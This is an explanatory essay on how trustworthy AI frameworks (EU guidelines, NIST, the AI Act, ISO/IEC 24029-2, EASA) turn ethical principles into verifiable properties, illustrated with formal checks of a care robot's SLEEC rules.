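# Combining ethical principles with formal verification in trustworthy AI frameworks

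## What the frameworks combine: principles, properties and proofs

A trustworthy AI framework is a document or method that lists the principles and properties an AI system should satisfy and explains how to show that it does. The list usually includes both ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness and the prevention of harm, and engineering properties, such as reliability and security. Engineers have long asked for evidence of the engineering properties. The strictest kind of evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification in every case the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, written so that a machine can check it. Much of the work of applying a framework is translating ethical principles into specifications and recording which parts of each principle the specification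 leaves out.

### A principle, a property and a check

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses a care robot called ALMI as its running example. ALMI is a prototype mobile robot with an arm, intended for the home of someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It fetches the ingredients for a pasta dish, reminds the user of the next step and calls emergency support if it finds the user lying on the floor. A robot with these duties may well carry a camera, which raises questions about the privacy of the user and visitors.

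"Respect the user's privacy" is a principle. Engineers can't check the robot's software directly against it, because it leaves open what counts as a disclosure and whether the user's daughter may look through the camera after a fall. A property is specific enough to be either true or false for any given robot, such as "No video leaves the house" (an illustration, not one of ALMI's published rules). To check this property, engineers could prove from the program text that no path leads from the camera's data to the network connection. They could also test the robot by recording its network traffic for a week and searching it for video. Or they could install a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and raises an alarm or intervenes when a rule is about to be broken. Here, the monitor would block video at the router.

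Each check misses something different. The proof covers every run of the program as the engineers modelled it, but not the cloud speech service that a supplier adds later. The test covers real hardware, but only for one week. The monitor works for as long as it runs, provided it can recognise video, which encryption may prevent. Even a perfect check of this property would not cover the whole principle, since a robot that keeps all its video at home could still send out a written log of when the user bathes.

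Calinescu and colleagues use the word "proxy" for the stand-in that connects a principle to something a robot can do. Asking for the user's assent, for example, is a proxy for respecting autonomy. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a healthcare robot opens the curtains when the user asks. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. A nurse watching the robot could record each time it broke this rule, but she would have to settle what "respect the patient's dignity" meant before she could record violations of that principle.

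### What the properties mean

Reliability, resilience, security and privacy are properties. None of them is a technique, and engineers can check each one in several ways.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that draws on definitions from NIST, the US standards institute, defines reliability as dependable performance under specified conditions. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) gives the usual engineering measure, which is the probability that a system performs its intended function under stated conditions for a stated period. Robustness concerns whether performance holds when conditions change. A fall detector that works in daylight, as its designers planned, but fails when someone closes the curtains is reliable but not robust. Local robustness is a narrower, fully mathematical version for neural networks.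 A network f is locally robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, meaning that its decision stays the same for all inputs within a distance ε of x.

Resilience is the ability to maintain or restore acceptable service after something has gone wrong. A robot that gets lost when the lights go out but then recovers is resilient, whereas a robust robot would not get lost. Writers often do not clearly distinguish the two terms, and the simulation survey's glossary describes robustness as what makes a system resilient.

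Security means protecting a system and its information from people who have no right to read, alter or disable them. Even a rare fault can matter if an attacker can trigger it deliberately. A voice-controlled device that misinterprets one command in a thousand may be reliable enough for a kitchen, but an attacker who discovers which command it is can play it repeatedly. Privacy concerns what others may collect, infer, use and disclose about a person. A secure system can still violate privacy, for example when the manufacturer's staff use valid passwords to watch the video it records.

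*Landseer* (2026), a study of defences for machine learning, shows that two checks of the same property can be very different. Privacy can be assessed by calculating the privacy budget of a system that uses differential privacy. This budget limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. Privacy can also be assessed by attacking the system and measuring how often the attacker can tell whether a given person's record was in the training data. The calculation gives a guarantee if its assumptions hold, but the attack only measures how often that attack works, and a cleverer one may succeed where it fails.

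The same choice between proof, test and monitor exists for the other properties. For a care robot it might look like this:

| Property | Example | Proof | Test | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The robot calls for help within four minutes of a detected fall | Exhaustive search through the states of the control design | Staged falls and a stopwatch | A timer that alerts a carer after three minutes without a call |
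| Robustness | Dim light does not change the fall detector's answer | A neural network verifier, for a stated range of brightness | Darkened copies of test images | A warning when the picture is darker than any training image |
| Resilience | The robot has a working alarm line again within a minute of losing its network | Exhaustive search through the recovery logic | Unplugging the router | A regular signal whose absence starts the backup line |
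| Security | Only the family and the care service can give commands | Proof of the login protocol against a stated attacker | Hired attackers | An alarm on any command without a valid signature |

Verification and validation are separate questions, and testing can help with either. The simulation survey defines verification as "are we building the model right?" and validation as "are we building the right model?" For the robot, verification means checking its behaviour against the specification, and validation means checking the specification against what the people in the house need. One of ALMI's draft rules forbade the robot to call emergency support for a fallen user who did not assent. An unconscious user cannot assent, so a robot could have passed verification against that rule and still failed to call for help.

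### How two lists became one

The engineering half of today's frameworks comes from trustworthy computing. In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) traces this field to a 1999 report of the US National Academies, whose committee wanted networked systems to do what people expect of them and nothing else, despite power cuts, operator mistakes and attacks. The US National Science Foundation, where Wing had earlier promoted this research, has run a series of programmes on trust in computing since 2001.

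Industry had more immediate reasons. In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft's products, and some customers began to reconsider its web server. In Microsoft's *celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), someone who was there recalls that an executive, Craig Mundie, proposed four pillars: security, privacy, reliability and business practices. Bill Gates announced the programme to all employees in January 2002 and asked for products as dependable as electricity, water and the telephone. Wing, who calls the last pillar "business integrity", notes that only the other three were aimed at the customer. This early list therefore covered both the company's conduct and the properties of its software.

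Wing counts six properties that came out of two decades of work. Reliability means that the system does the right thing, and safety means that it does no harm. Security is about its vulnerability to attack, and privacy is about protecting a person's identity and data. Availability means that the system is up when someone needs it, and usability means that a human can use it easily.

AI systems later failed in ways that these six properties did not describe well. Wing cites risk assessment tools in US courts that showed bias against Black people, recruiting tools biased against women, and a classifier that no longer recognised a stop sign after someone had added graffiti. She therefore added accuracy on new data, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and ethics, by which she meant collecting data and using results ethically. She left the list open to properties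 not yet identified. The published version of *Trustworthy AI* credits the research community around a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and a group at Microsoft Research that had added an "E" for ethics. Accuracy and robustness are not ethical ideas in themselves, so her additions already mixed ethical properties with others. Resilience is not among the original six or her additions, though NIST now pairs it with security.

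*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports interviews with practitioners about what "trustworthy" means for software that includes generative AI. Their answers converged on a system that consistently does what it should and nothing else. This is still close to the 1999 definition, and it does not include fairness as a separate property.

### From M ⊨ P to D, M ⊨ P

Wing's larger aim was to ask how far formal verification could serve the combined list. She begins with the task as specialists in formal methods have always written it:

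M ⊨ P

This reads "M satisfies P". M is the thing to verify, either a program or an abstract model of a larger system, and P is the property, written in a formal logic. In her example, M is a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to avoid interfering with each other, and P is the property that the program never deadlocks, meaning its parts never get stuck waiting for one another. P contains an implicit "for all" because it has to hold for every possible run, and no amount of testing can go through them all.

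An attempt at a proof can end in three ways, one of which is that the property is proved. For example, suppose a program receives a whole number x and returns x² + 1, and P is the property that the result is always positive. Testing every whole number is impossible, but P can be proved in one line, since x² is never negative and x² + 1 is therefore at least 1.

Now let M be the same program on a machine that stores numbers in 32 bits and wraps round to negative values above 2,147,483,647. The square of 46,341 is 2,147,488,281, so the machine returns a negative number for that input. The input is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the system breaks its specification. The earlier proof is still correct, but it was about a different M, and a proof holds only for the model it is about. A counterexample can also be a sequence of events. Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design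 for ALMI that let the robot finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. Their verification tool returned a trace in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the call for help comes after five ticks of the clock, where the rule allows four minutes.

The attempt can also end undecided. Suppose a program computes y = x − x for x between 0 and 1, and P is the property that y never exceeds 0.5. The result is always 0, so P is true. But a tool that tracks only ranges would put x between 0 and 1, −x between −1 and 0, and y therefore between −1 and 1. It cannot confirm P, and there is no counterexample to find. A sound verifier, one that never reports a false property as proved, has to return "unknown" in this case. Many tools for neural networks also stop without an answer because they run out of time.

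A yearly contest for such tools scores all three outcomes. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and none for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The large penalty makes sense because a false "proved" may put an unsafe component into someone's home, while an "unknown" only leaves the engineer without an answer.

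Few systems work in isolation, so the next form of the task makes the surroundings explicit:

E, M ⊨ P

E specifies the environment. If M is a device driver, E might model the operating system; if M is a self-driving car, E has to include traffic, roads and pedestrians. For the care robot, a proof that help is called in time might assume that the telephone line works and that the fall detector reports every fall. Writing these assumptions into E lets a reviewer see which ones to examine, though they may still be false.

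The assumption about the fall detector causes trouble for the older method. The detector is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training data rather than written instructions. A reviewer can find the line that sets the four-minute limit elsewhere in the robot's software, but no line in the detector defines a fall. Wing compares a deep neural network to a huge structure of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write. The properties to be verified also differ. Freedom from deadlock is a yes-or-no property of discrete states, whereas robustness ranges over continuous quantities, and fairness and differential privacy involve averages or probabilities.

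Wing also describes learned models as inherently probabilistic and the labels on a network's connections as probabilities, which is imprecise. The labels are ordinary real numbers, often negative, and a trained image classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image. Probability comes in through which images the classifier happens to receive and how people interpret its output scores. The distinction matters because a tool can reason exactly about a fixed function of real numbers.

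*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the stronger claim that engineers can only test neural networks, so they can refute a property but never prove it. This is wrong as a general claim, because the contest tools do prove properties of particular networks. In a typical contest task, a tool is given one network that recognises handwritten digits, one image, a distance ε and a time limit, and must determine whether the network is locally robust at that image. The paper's other example, a question whose answer is "Paris", is more convincing. No formal rule leads from the question to the answer, so nobody can write down a specification P that captures being right.

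Even where a specification exists, the detector has to work on pictures that nobody has seen yet. Wing therefore proposes a third form, in which M is the learned model itself:

D, M ⊨ P

D stands for the data, which includes both the available data that developers use for training and testing and the unseen data that the model will receive in use. The unseen data might be represented by a probability distribution or by a random process that generates inputs. Suppose P is the property that the detector misses at most one fall in a hundred. This rate has no meaning without a description of the falls it covers, including the homes, the lighting and the ages of the people who fall.

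The "for all" in such a proof need not cover every conceivable data distribution, because a model only has to work on the sort of data the real world produces. Somebody therefore has to choose which distributions count. For robustness, D could be every change to an image within a small fixed distance, as in local robustness. Wing finds it more interesting to cover semantically meaningful changes, such as rotating or darkening the image. The right choice depends on the task. A system that detects cars on the road should ignore a dented door, but a system that inspects cars at the end of a production line should flag it. For fairness, a recruiting tool that treats one population of applicants fairly should also treat similar populations fairly in future, which requires a definition of "similar".

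Wing points out that this approach can be circular. Any description of unseen data rests on assumptions, which may be the same ones used to build the model. If they are wrong, the error affects both the model and the proof. As directions for research, she proposes checking D separately with statistical methods, or starting with a D simple enough for a person to inspect and then revising D, M or P as problems appear. Five years later, her lecture notes in *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2025) give the same formula and still include how to specify the unseen data among the questions.

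### Properties that may have no formula

Some entries on the combined list may never be expressible in P. Wing says in the 2020 paper that nobody has yet formalized transparency or ethics, that it may not be possible to do so, and that verification can only cover what people can formalize. She says the same of usability, so the problem is older than AI. The published version adds a partial way forward, using laws, policies and social norms as the context for a narrower question that has a formal answer.

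The 2025 lecture notes contain an example of such a question, though they do not present it as one. They list the three Belmont principles from research ethics: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Under respect for persons, the notes say that people should always know when they are talking to a chatbot. An engineer can turn part of that into the property that a notice appears before the first reply in every conversation, and she could prove it for ordinary software. The proof would not show whether a care robot's user, who may be confused or half asleep, understands the notice, so she would have to ask the user.

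## Choosing a framework and reading what it demands

An engineer who has to produce evidence starts with the framework that applies to her system. She must comply with any law that covers it, but she can choose which voluntary guidelines and technical standards to follow, and many projects use several together.

Five frameworks are likely to come up in Europe or the United States. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019 and a matching checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), in 2020. NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)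 published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024.

| Framework | Principles or properties it names | Evidence it accepts | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines and ALTAI | Seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability | Answers to a checklist, tests, monitoring, documentation | Allowed, as one technical method among several |
| NIST framework | Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI | Measurements, tests, expert judgement, a record of what nobody could measure | Allowed, since the choice of method is open |
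| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Declared accuracy figures and technical documentation | Not mentioned |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness of neural networks | Proofs of four kinds of property | The subject of the standard, which is itself voluntary |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | The seven EU requirements, with detailed safety and security objectives | Safety and security assessments, tests, data checks, legal records | "Promising" for robustness, and the named example for checking a converted network |

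### The EU guidelines and their checklist

The expert group began with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can find out how a system reaches its decisions. From these it derived seven requirements: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and proper handling of data, transparency, fairness and non-discrimination, benefit to society and the environment, and accountability. The group also held that trustworthy AI must be lawful, but its guidelines deal with ethics and robustness, not the law.

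ALTAI turns the seven requirements into questions that developers answer about their own system. One question is whether they have defined risks, risk metrics and risk levels for each use. A "yes" shows only that somebody wrote the metrics down, not that they chose the right ones or that the system meets them, and no outside body has to check the answer.

The guidelines provide a route to formal verification. Their technical methods include "white list" rules that a system should always follow, "black list" restrictions that it should never break, more complex provable guarantees, and runtime monitoring by a separate process. For the care robot, "call for help within four minutes of a detected fall" could go on the white list and "send video out of the house" on the black list. The guidelines include no method for deciding whether such rules capture the principle behind them, which is often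 harder than proving that the system follows them.

### The NIST framework

NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. An organisation governs its AI risks by making people responsible for them, maps the setting in which it will use the system, measures the risks and then manages them. It should look for seven characteristics in a system: that it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

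Under NIST's framework, a proof that the robot's fall detector is locally robust around 500 images and the detector's error rate on a test set would both count as measurements. NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Two companies could follow the framework faithfully, and one could release a detector that misses one fall in a thousand while the other releases one that misses one in ten.

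Under the measuring function, the organisation should document any risk or characteristic that it will not or cannot measure. This instruction is especially useful to someone combining ethics with proof. A team that has proved the four-minute limit but has no measure of whether the user feels watched would have to record that gap alongside the proof.

NIST has added to the framework since 2023, publishing a profile for generative AI in 2024 and separate guidance on evaluating differential privacy. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Anyone claiming to follow the framework should therefore state which version they used.

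### Article 15 and its standards

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems under the AI Act, so a company first has to determine whether its system is high-risk. The Commission has drafted guidance with examples to help companies do this. The closing date for comments is 23 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026).

A high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Robustness here includes coping with errors and faults, for instance through backup systems, so it overlaps with what engineers call resilience. The cybersecurity paragraph lists several attacks, including tampering with training data and altering inputs to make a model fail.

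The article contains no numerical requirements, such as how many falls a fall detector may miss or over what distance ε its decision should stay the same. It doesn't mention formal proof either, though a company could include a proof in the technical documentation that the Act requires.

Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request, should supply some of this detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and the first of their drafts to reach public enquiry, in October 2025, covered quality management rather than accuracy or robustness.

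The EU then changed the dates when the duties themselves take effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Until a standard sets thresholds, providers have to choose and defend their own.

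### A standard for proofs about networks

ISO/IEC 24029-2 is much narrower and more mathematical than the other frameworks. It covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks, and it distinguishes four kinds of property.

Suppose the fall detector gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 and raises the alarm above 0.5. Stability means the decision stays the same throughout a stated range of inputs. Sensitivity is how far the score moves as the input changes. If a verifier shows that dimming one picture of a fall by up to 30% keeps the score between 0.55 and 0.95, the detector is stable over that range of dimming, because it always raises the alarm, but it is also quite sensitive. Relevance concerns which parts of the input affect the result, so checking it could expose a detector that reacts to the carpet and ignores the person.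 Reachability concerns whether a system that starts from given states can ever enter a set of bad ones.

The standard doesn't establish whether 30% is enough. Homes at night may be darker than that, so someone has to check. A company could apply the standard correctly and still prove a property too weak to protect anyone, so a reviewer needs to see the stated range as well as the claim of conformity.

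### Aviation: ethics and proof in one process

The EASA concept paper includes an ethics-based assessment and formal methods in the same approval process. Issue 2 covers Level 1 systems, which assist a human, and Level 2 systems, which can act automatically under full human oversight. The paper is guidance issued ahead of regulation and has four building blocks.

The applicant starts with the trustworthiness analysis, describing the system and its intended use, then assessing its safety, security and ethics. The AI assurance block covers how the developers collected data, trained the model and verified it, as well as the records they need for monitoring and accident investigation. The human factors block covers explanations for users and the division of work between people and the system. AI safety risk mitigation addresses the uncertainty that remains because nobody can fully inspect how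 the model works.

Applicants can adjust the depth of most of this work to the system's level and criticality, but they must always complete the trustworthiness analysis in full. EASA also lets them use risk mitigation, such as a backup system, to make up for gaps in AI assurance or explainability, but not for gaps in the safety, security or ethics assessments.

The ethics assessment follows ALTAI, whose seven requirements EASA calls "gears". The evidence varies widely between gears. For technical robustness and safety, EASA considers every ALTAI question answered if the applicant meets the paper's technical objectives. For privacy, the applicant complies with data protection law and confirms it, for example with a data protection impact assessment. This provides a legal record but does not mathematically bound what the system could disclose. For fairness, the applicant first checks whether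 the system could affect people's equal treatment and, if not, records that finding.

Human oversight shows how a vague worry can become something to test. EASA accepts reliance on a system and rejects overreliance, and it draws the line at whether users can still oversee what the system does. The applicant therefore has to test users' ability to exercise oversight. (The paper refers to its objective IMP-09 for these tests, but IMP-09 is about the stability of the model, and requirements-based testing comes under IMP-11. An applicant would do well to ask which one EASA means.)

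Formal methods appear at two points in the AI assurance part of the framework. One is objective LM-13, which covers whether the trained model stays robust in adverse conditions such as snow or fog. EASA calls formal methods promising for this purpose but notes that current research limits them to local evaluations, meaning checks around particular inputs. It also suggests using them to search for inputs that make the model fail, which developers can add to the training data before they retrain.

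The other point comes after training, when engineers convert the network for the aircraft's computer and may store its numbers less precisely. A score of 0.501 could become 0.499 and reverse a decision. As with the 32-bit program that squared 46,341, the proof would then cover a different M from the one on the aircraft. Objective IMP-06 requires the applicant to verify that the conversion has not damaged the model's properties. EASA expects this to require "specific verification methods" and gives formal methods as its only example. However, an introductory passage also mentions rerunning the same tests and comparing the results, so EASA does not firmly require proof.

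Elsewhere, assurance depends mostly on testing. Developers have to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the learned component must work, and evaluate performance for every pair of its parameters. Suppose the domain for a landing camera has ten parameters, such as rain, sun angle and runway slope, each with four settings. There are 45 pairs of parameters and 16 combinations of settings for each pair, which makes 720 combinations to cover. Each test sets all ten parameters, so it covers 45 of these at once. Testing every combination of all ten parameters would take 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, tests. Tests that cover every pair could easily miss a fault that occurs only when rain, low sun and a steep runway are combined.

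In this process, a robustness proof counts towards technical robustness and safety, because EASA ties that gear to its technical objectives, but it contributes nothing to the privacy or fairness assessments. EASA also limits where applicants may use machine learning. It will initially refuse learned components at aviation's two highest development assurance levels, which apply where a failure would have the most serious effects. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled training data, it will accept only a low assurance level, partly because the methods for predicting performance on new data are less mature.

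### What the rule proposal changed

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that aviation's own rules take the high-risk requirements into account. EASA responded on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Its terms of reference for this work list Issue 2 of the concept paper as the basis. The main change is that objectives applicants could treat as early guidance would become part of a regulatory framework. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that EASA itself considers the most significant change to be a single framework for all aviation sectors.

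*How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone blog 120magl, summarizes the draft article by article and refers readers to the official text. By its account, the specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and exclude systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in use, and AI verification tools whose output no human independently checks. According to the post, "extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion operating hours. Testing alone can't establish such a rate, because 95% confidence would require about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years of continuous operation. Aviation therefore also has to rely on design analysis, which is still immature for learned components, and this makes the exclusion of catastrophic failures easier to understand.

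The ethics assessment was kept, with some changes, in the move towards regulation. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a slide presentation by Waller, the agency's representative in Southeast Asia, shows overreliance moving from the ethics objectives to human factors. Consistent with this, the draft wording in Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* still rules out emotional attachment, addictive behaviour and manipulation for Level 2 systems, but no longer lists overreliance. The change makes some sense, since human factors specialists already know how to test whether a pilot is paying attention.

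Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would incorporate the general framework into the rules for each aviation domain. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, lists the first proposal among its recent work but not the second. It also sets out a rule that an AI-based tool may need no approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but does need approval if people rely on the output unchecked in safety-related work. An AI tool that writes proofs for a conventional proof checker to confirm would seem to fall under the first case.

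Meanwhile, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and two more kinds of AI: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and facts.

### From regulation to tools: the French work

In *No Trust without regulation!*, Terrier (2023) considers what formal methods can do for both symbolic AI and learned systems. He argues that nobody can certify a level of safety without regulation and standards, and that these need tools that can show compliance. Which tools will work depends on the kind of specification available.

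The rules in a symbolic system have an exact mathematical meaning, so a prover can work on them directly. However, there may be too many rules for it to handle, and developers often don't specify what the whole system should do. Some learned systems also have an exact specification. Terrier's example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose network should advise manoeuvres that are already defined mathematically. In these cases the main obstacle is the amount of computation. A simulator can sometimes serve as the specification, since it describes exactly which scene produced each image.

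Many learned systems have no formal specification. For the fall detector, engineers can still formalise a disturbance, such as a range of brightness, and prove robustness to it. Such a proof shows that the detector's answer stays the same across that range, even if its answer for the original picture was wrong.

The CEA applied both approaches, checking a specification and analysing robustness, to a system that deals with broken anchor lines on Technip Energies' offshore platforms. Terrier reports that the work formally demonstrated the system's safe operating domain and robustness to realistic disturbances. He doesn't give the size of the network, the properties checked or the range of disturbances, so the case shows that industrial use is possible, but not how hard it was or how much the proofs covered.

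CAISAR is the CEA's attempt to make such work routine. The platform brings several verification tools together, so an engineer can write a property once and pass it to whichever tool suits the problem. This is useful because verifiers differ in which networks and properties they can handle. The engineer still has to supply the property, since CAISAR can't derive one from Article 15 or from a principle of fairness.

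Terrier answers sceptics by pointing out that three well-known computer scientists predicted in 1979 that program verification was bound to fail, yet certification processes in aeronautics, railways and nuclear power now recommend it. The comparison is encouraging about computing power and tools, which did improve, but less so about specifications. Critical software in those industries starts from detailed written requirements, while engineers usually can't trace a value inside a neural network back to any requirement, as Terrier himself acknowledges.

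### Whether frameworks change what people do

Mittelstadt (2019) makes the best-known case against relying on lists of principles in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. He compares AI with medicine, where ethical principles have had some success, and finds that AI lacks four things: common aims and duties towards the people affected, a long professional history with its own norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. Two developers can both endorse "fairness" but build incompatible systems, and nobody is in a position to correct either.

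An experiment supports part of this. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Telling some participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional computing association, had no observed effect on their decisions compared with a control group. Participants only read the code and answered hypothetical questions, so the result is weak evidence about a framework that an auditor enforces over a two-year project.

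There is little direct evidence about how frameworks are used. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *Never trust, always verify*, write that the application of AI principles in practice is limited and that differing interpretations can bias implementations. Their own data can't show that application is limited, because it covers what organisations publish, not what their engineers do afterwards. They collected 100 reports published between 2017 and 2022 by governments, companies and other bodies on six continents, drew 100 principles from them and counted keywords such as "fairness" and "robustness".

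Companies' own accounts have the opposite weakness, since they describe practice without measuring it. *Trustworthy AI*, a June 2026 overview by the aerospace and defence company Thales that shares its title with Wing's paper, merges EU, OECD, UNESCO and ISO documents into four pillars: validity, security, transparency and responsibility. Thales puts bias evaluation under validity, next to reliability and performance, whereas the EU guidelines make fairness a separate requirement. The Thales arrangement may encourage engineers to measure bias like any other defect, but it could also lead them to overlook fairness complaints that no metric captures.

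EASA has surveyed aviation professionals about their attitudes to AI, but not about their use of frameworks. Waller reports that 231 people judged scenarios such as monitoring a pilot's physiological data or using AI to assign crews to flights. They rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each scenario, with an overall average of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* adds that about two-thirds rejected at least one scenario. In the six cases for which Waller gives figures, between 80.5% and 98.3% wanted regulation. Most respondents were senior and about a fifth worked for national aviation authorities, so the results may not represent younger staff or airline crews.

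Those answers fit the main reply to Mittelstadt, which is Terrier's argument that regulation, standards and tools give principles the accountability and methods they lacked. Voluntary principles may also have had more effect than their critics think. The expert group's guidelines were not binding in 2019, yet the AI Act's recitals cite them, and EASA used them as the basis for an assessment that applicants may soon have to complete. Nobody can measure yet whether that assessment will change the design of an aircraft system, because the specifications are still a proposal.

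## Turning ethical principles into rules and verifying a system against them

The EU guidelines allow for lists of things a system must always or never do, but someone has to write them. In March 2026, Calinescu and colleagues set out a five-stage method for doing this for robots and applied it to the ALMI care robot. The method produces SLEEC rules, which are social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms written as a trigger, a required response and, where necessary, exceptions. Exceptions are called defeaters because they switch off or change the rule.

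The team lists what the robot can do, gathers rules from the people concerned, checks the rules for conflicts and gaps, builds the robot, and verifies its design against the rules. If any stage fails, the team returns to an earlier one or ends the project.

### From capabilities to rules

The first stage covers capabilities that raise an ethical question, as a camera does for privacy, and those that let the robot meet an obligation. For example, if the robot can tell that someone is unwell, the duty of care requires that it should also be able to call for help. The ALMI team chose its two uses, helping with cooking and in an emergency, with potential users and carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona. Later work on the robot's norms added capabilities that neither task strictly needed. The robot can now check whether the user is busy before it interrupts her about a meal, and whether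 she agrees to a call after a fall.

In the second stage, ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users turn principles into rules. They pick a principle, find a proxy for it and match the proxy to a capability. For assent, the proxy for autonomy, the capability is speech recognition that can hear the user give it. They then ask when the robot should use that capability and write the answer as a rule. Three of ALMI's rules, slightly shortened, look like this:

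| Rule | Trigger and response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes | If the user is occupied, remind her later |
| R2 | when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes | If the user does not assent, make no call for 4 minutes |

R3, the rule that protects autonomy, covers only a small part of that principle. A user might refuse a call because she mistakenly thinks an ambulance will cost money, or agree because the robot frightens her. The rule treats a refusal based on a mistake the same as an informed one.

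### Checking the rules before building anything

People with different expertise write the rules, so the rules may conflict, as R2 and R3 do. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses a call. R3 then forbids the robot to call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm goes off at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, and the robot has to break one of the rules. The same happens for any alarm in the first two minutes. If the alarm goes off at minute 2.5, the robot can obey both rules by waiting until minute 4, but nobody would want it to wait that long in a fire.

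These times follow the four-minute ban in Calinescu and colleagues' rule table. They describe the ban in their prose as lasting three minutes, which would limit the conflict to alarms in the first minute. The two versions are different rules, so a reviewer should make sure that the checker is given the one the stakeholders agreed to.

The suggested repair cuts the ban to one minute. R2 allows two minutes after the alarm, so if the alarm follows the fall, the robot always has time to call after the ban ends. But if the alarm goes off ten seconds after the fall, the robot still has to wait another fifty seconds before calling about the fire. The repair also relies on the robot acting promptly. If the alarm comes 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not called by the time of the fall, its deadline is 30 seconds later, when the ban is still in force. A robot that calls as soon as it hears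 the alarm avoids this conflict.

A second fault involves only R3. A user who cannot respond, like the unconscious user in the earlier example, cannot assent, so R3 forbids the call she most needs. This contradicts the robot's purpose, but a tool can detect the contradiction only if someone has written that purpose down.

The team used two checkers, which detect different problems. The first translates each rule into tock-CSP, a notation that describes a system by the events it can perform and marks each unit of time with an event called "tock". A program called FDR then searches the possible sequences of events for conflicts, which are pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together, and redundancies, where obeying one rule guarantees obeying another. For example, a rule that required a call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant alongside R2.

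FDR compares the rules two at a time, so it can miss a conflict among three. For example, a robot might be required to answer the doorbell within two minutes, stay in the kitchen while the hob is on, and never turn off the hob itself. It can obey any two of these rules, but it can't obey all three when the bell rings and the user leaves the hob on.

The second checker, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole ruleset into a form of first-order logic and searches for a sequence of events that satisfies all of it. It too finds conflicts and redundancies, but it also checks the rules against two lists from the stakeholders. The rules are insufficient if they allow anything on the list of concerns, which is behaviour they should prevent, and over-restrictive if they rule out anything on the list of things the robot must remain able to do. This is how LEGOS-SLEEC finds the problem with the unconscious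 user, since no permitted sequence of events leads to a call for her. The tool translates its proof back into the language of the rules so that a lawyer or a carer can follow it.

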